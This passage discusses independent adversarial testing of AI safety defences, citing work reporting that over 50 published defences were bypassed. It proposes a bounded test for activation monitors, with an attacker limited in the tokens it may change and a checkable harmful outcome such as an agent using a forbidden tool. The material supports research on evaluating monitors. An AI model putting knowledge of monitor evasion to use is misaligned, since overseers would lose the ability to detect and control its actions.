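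Independent testing also matters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reports that outside researchers bypassed more than 50 published defences in earlier work. It predicts fewer such tests for language models, because the tests cost more and many researchers lack the resources or incentives to run them. A monitor may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously tested it.

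Rando and colleagues recommend working on smaller, well-defined problems. For activation monitors, that could mean a fixed open model, a published normal code, a limit on how many tokens the attacker may change, and a harmful result that a program can check, such as an agent using a forbidden tool. A monitor that failed this test would be unsuitable for use against informed attackers. Passing would not rule out failure against an attacker who could change any number of tokens.
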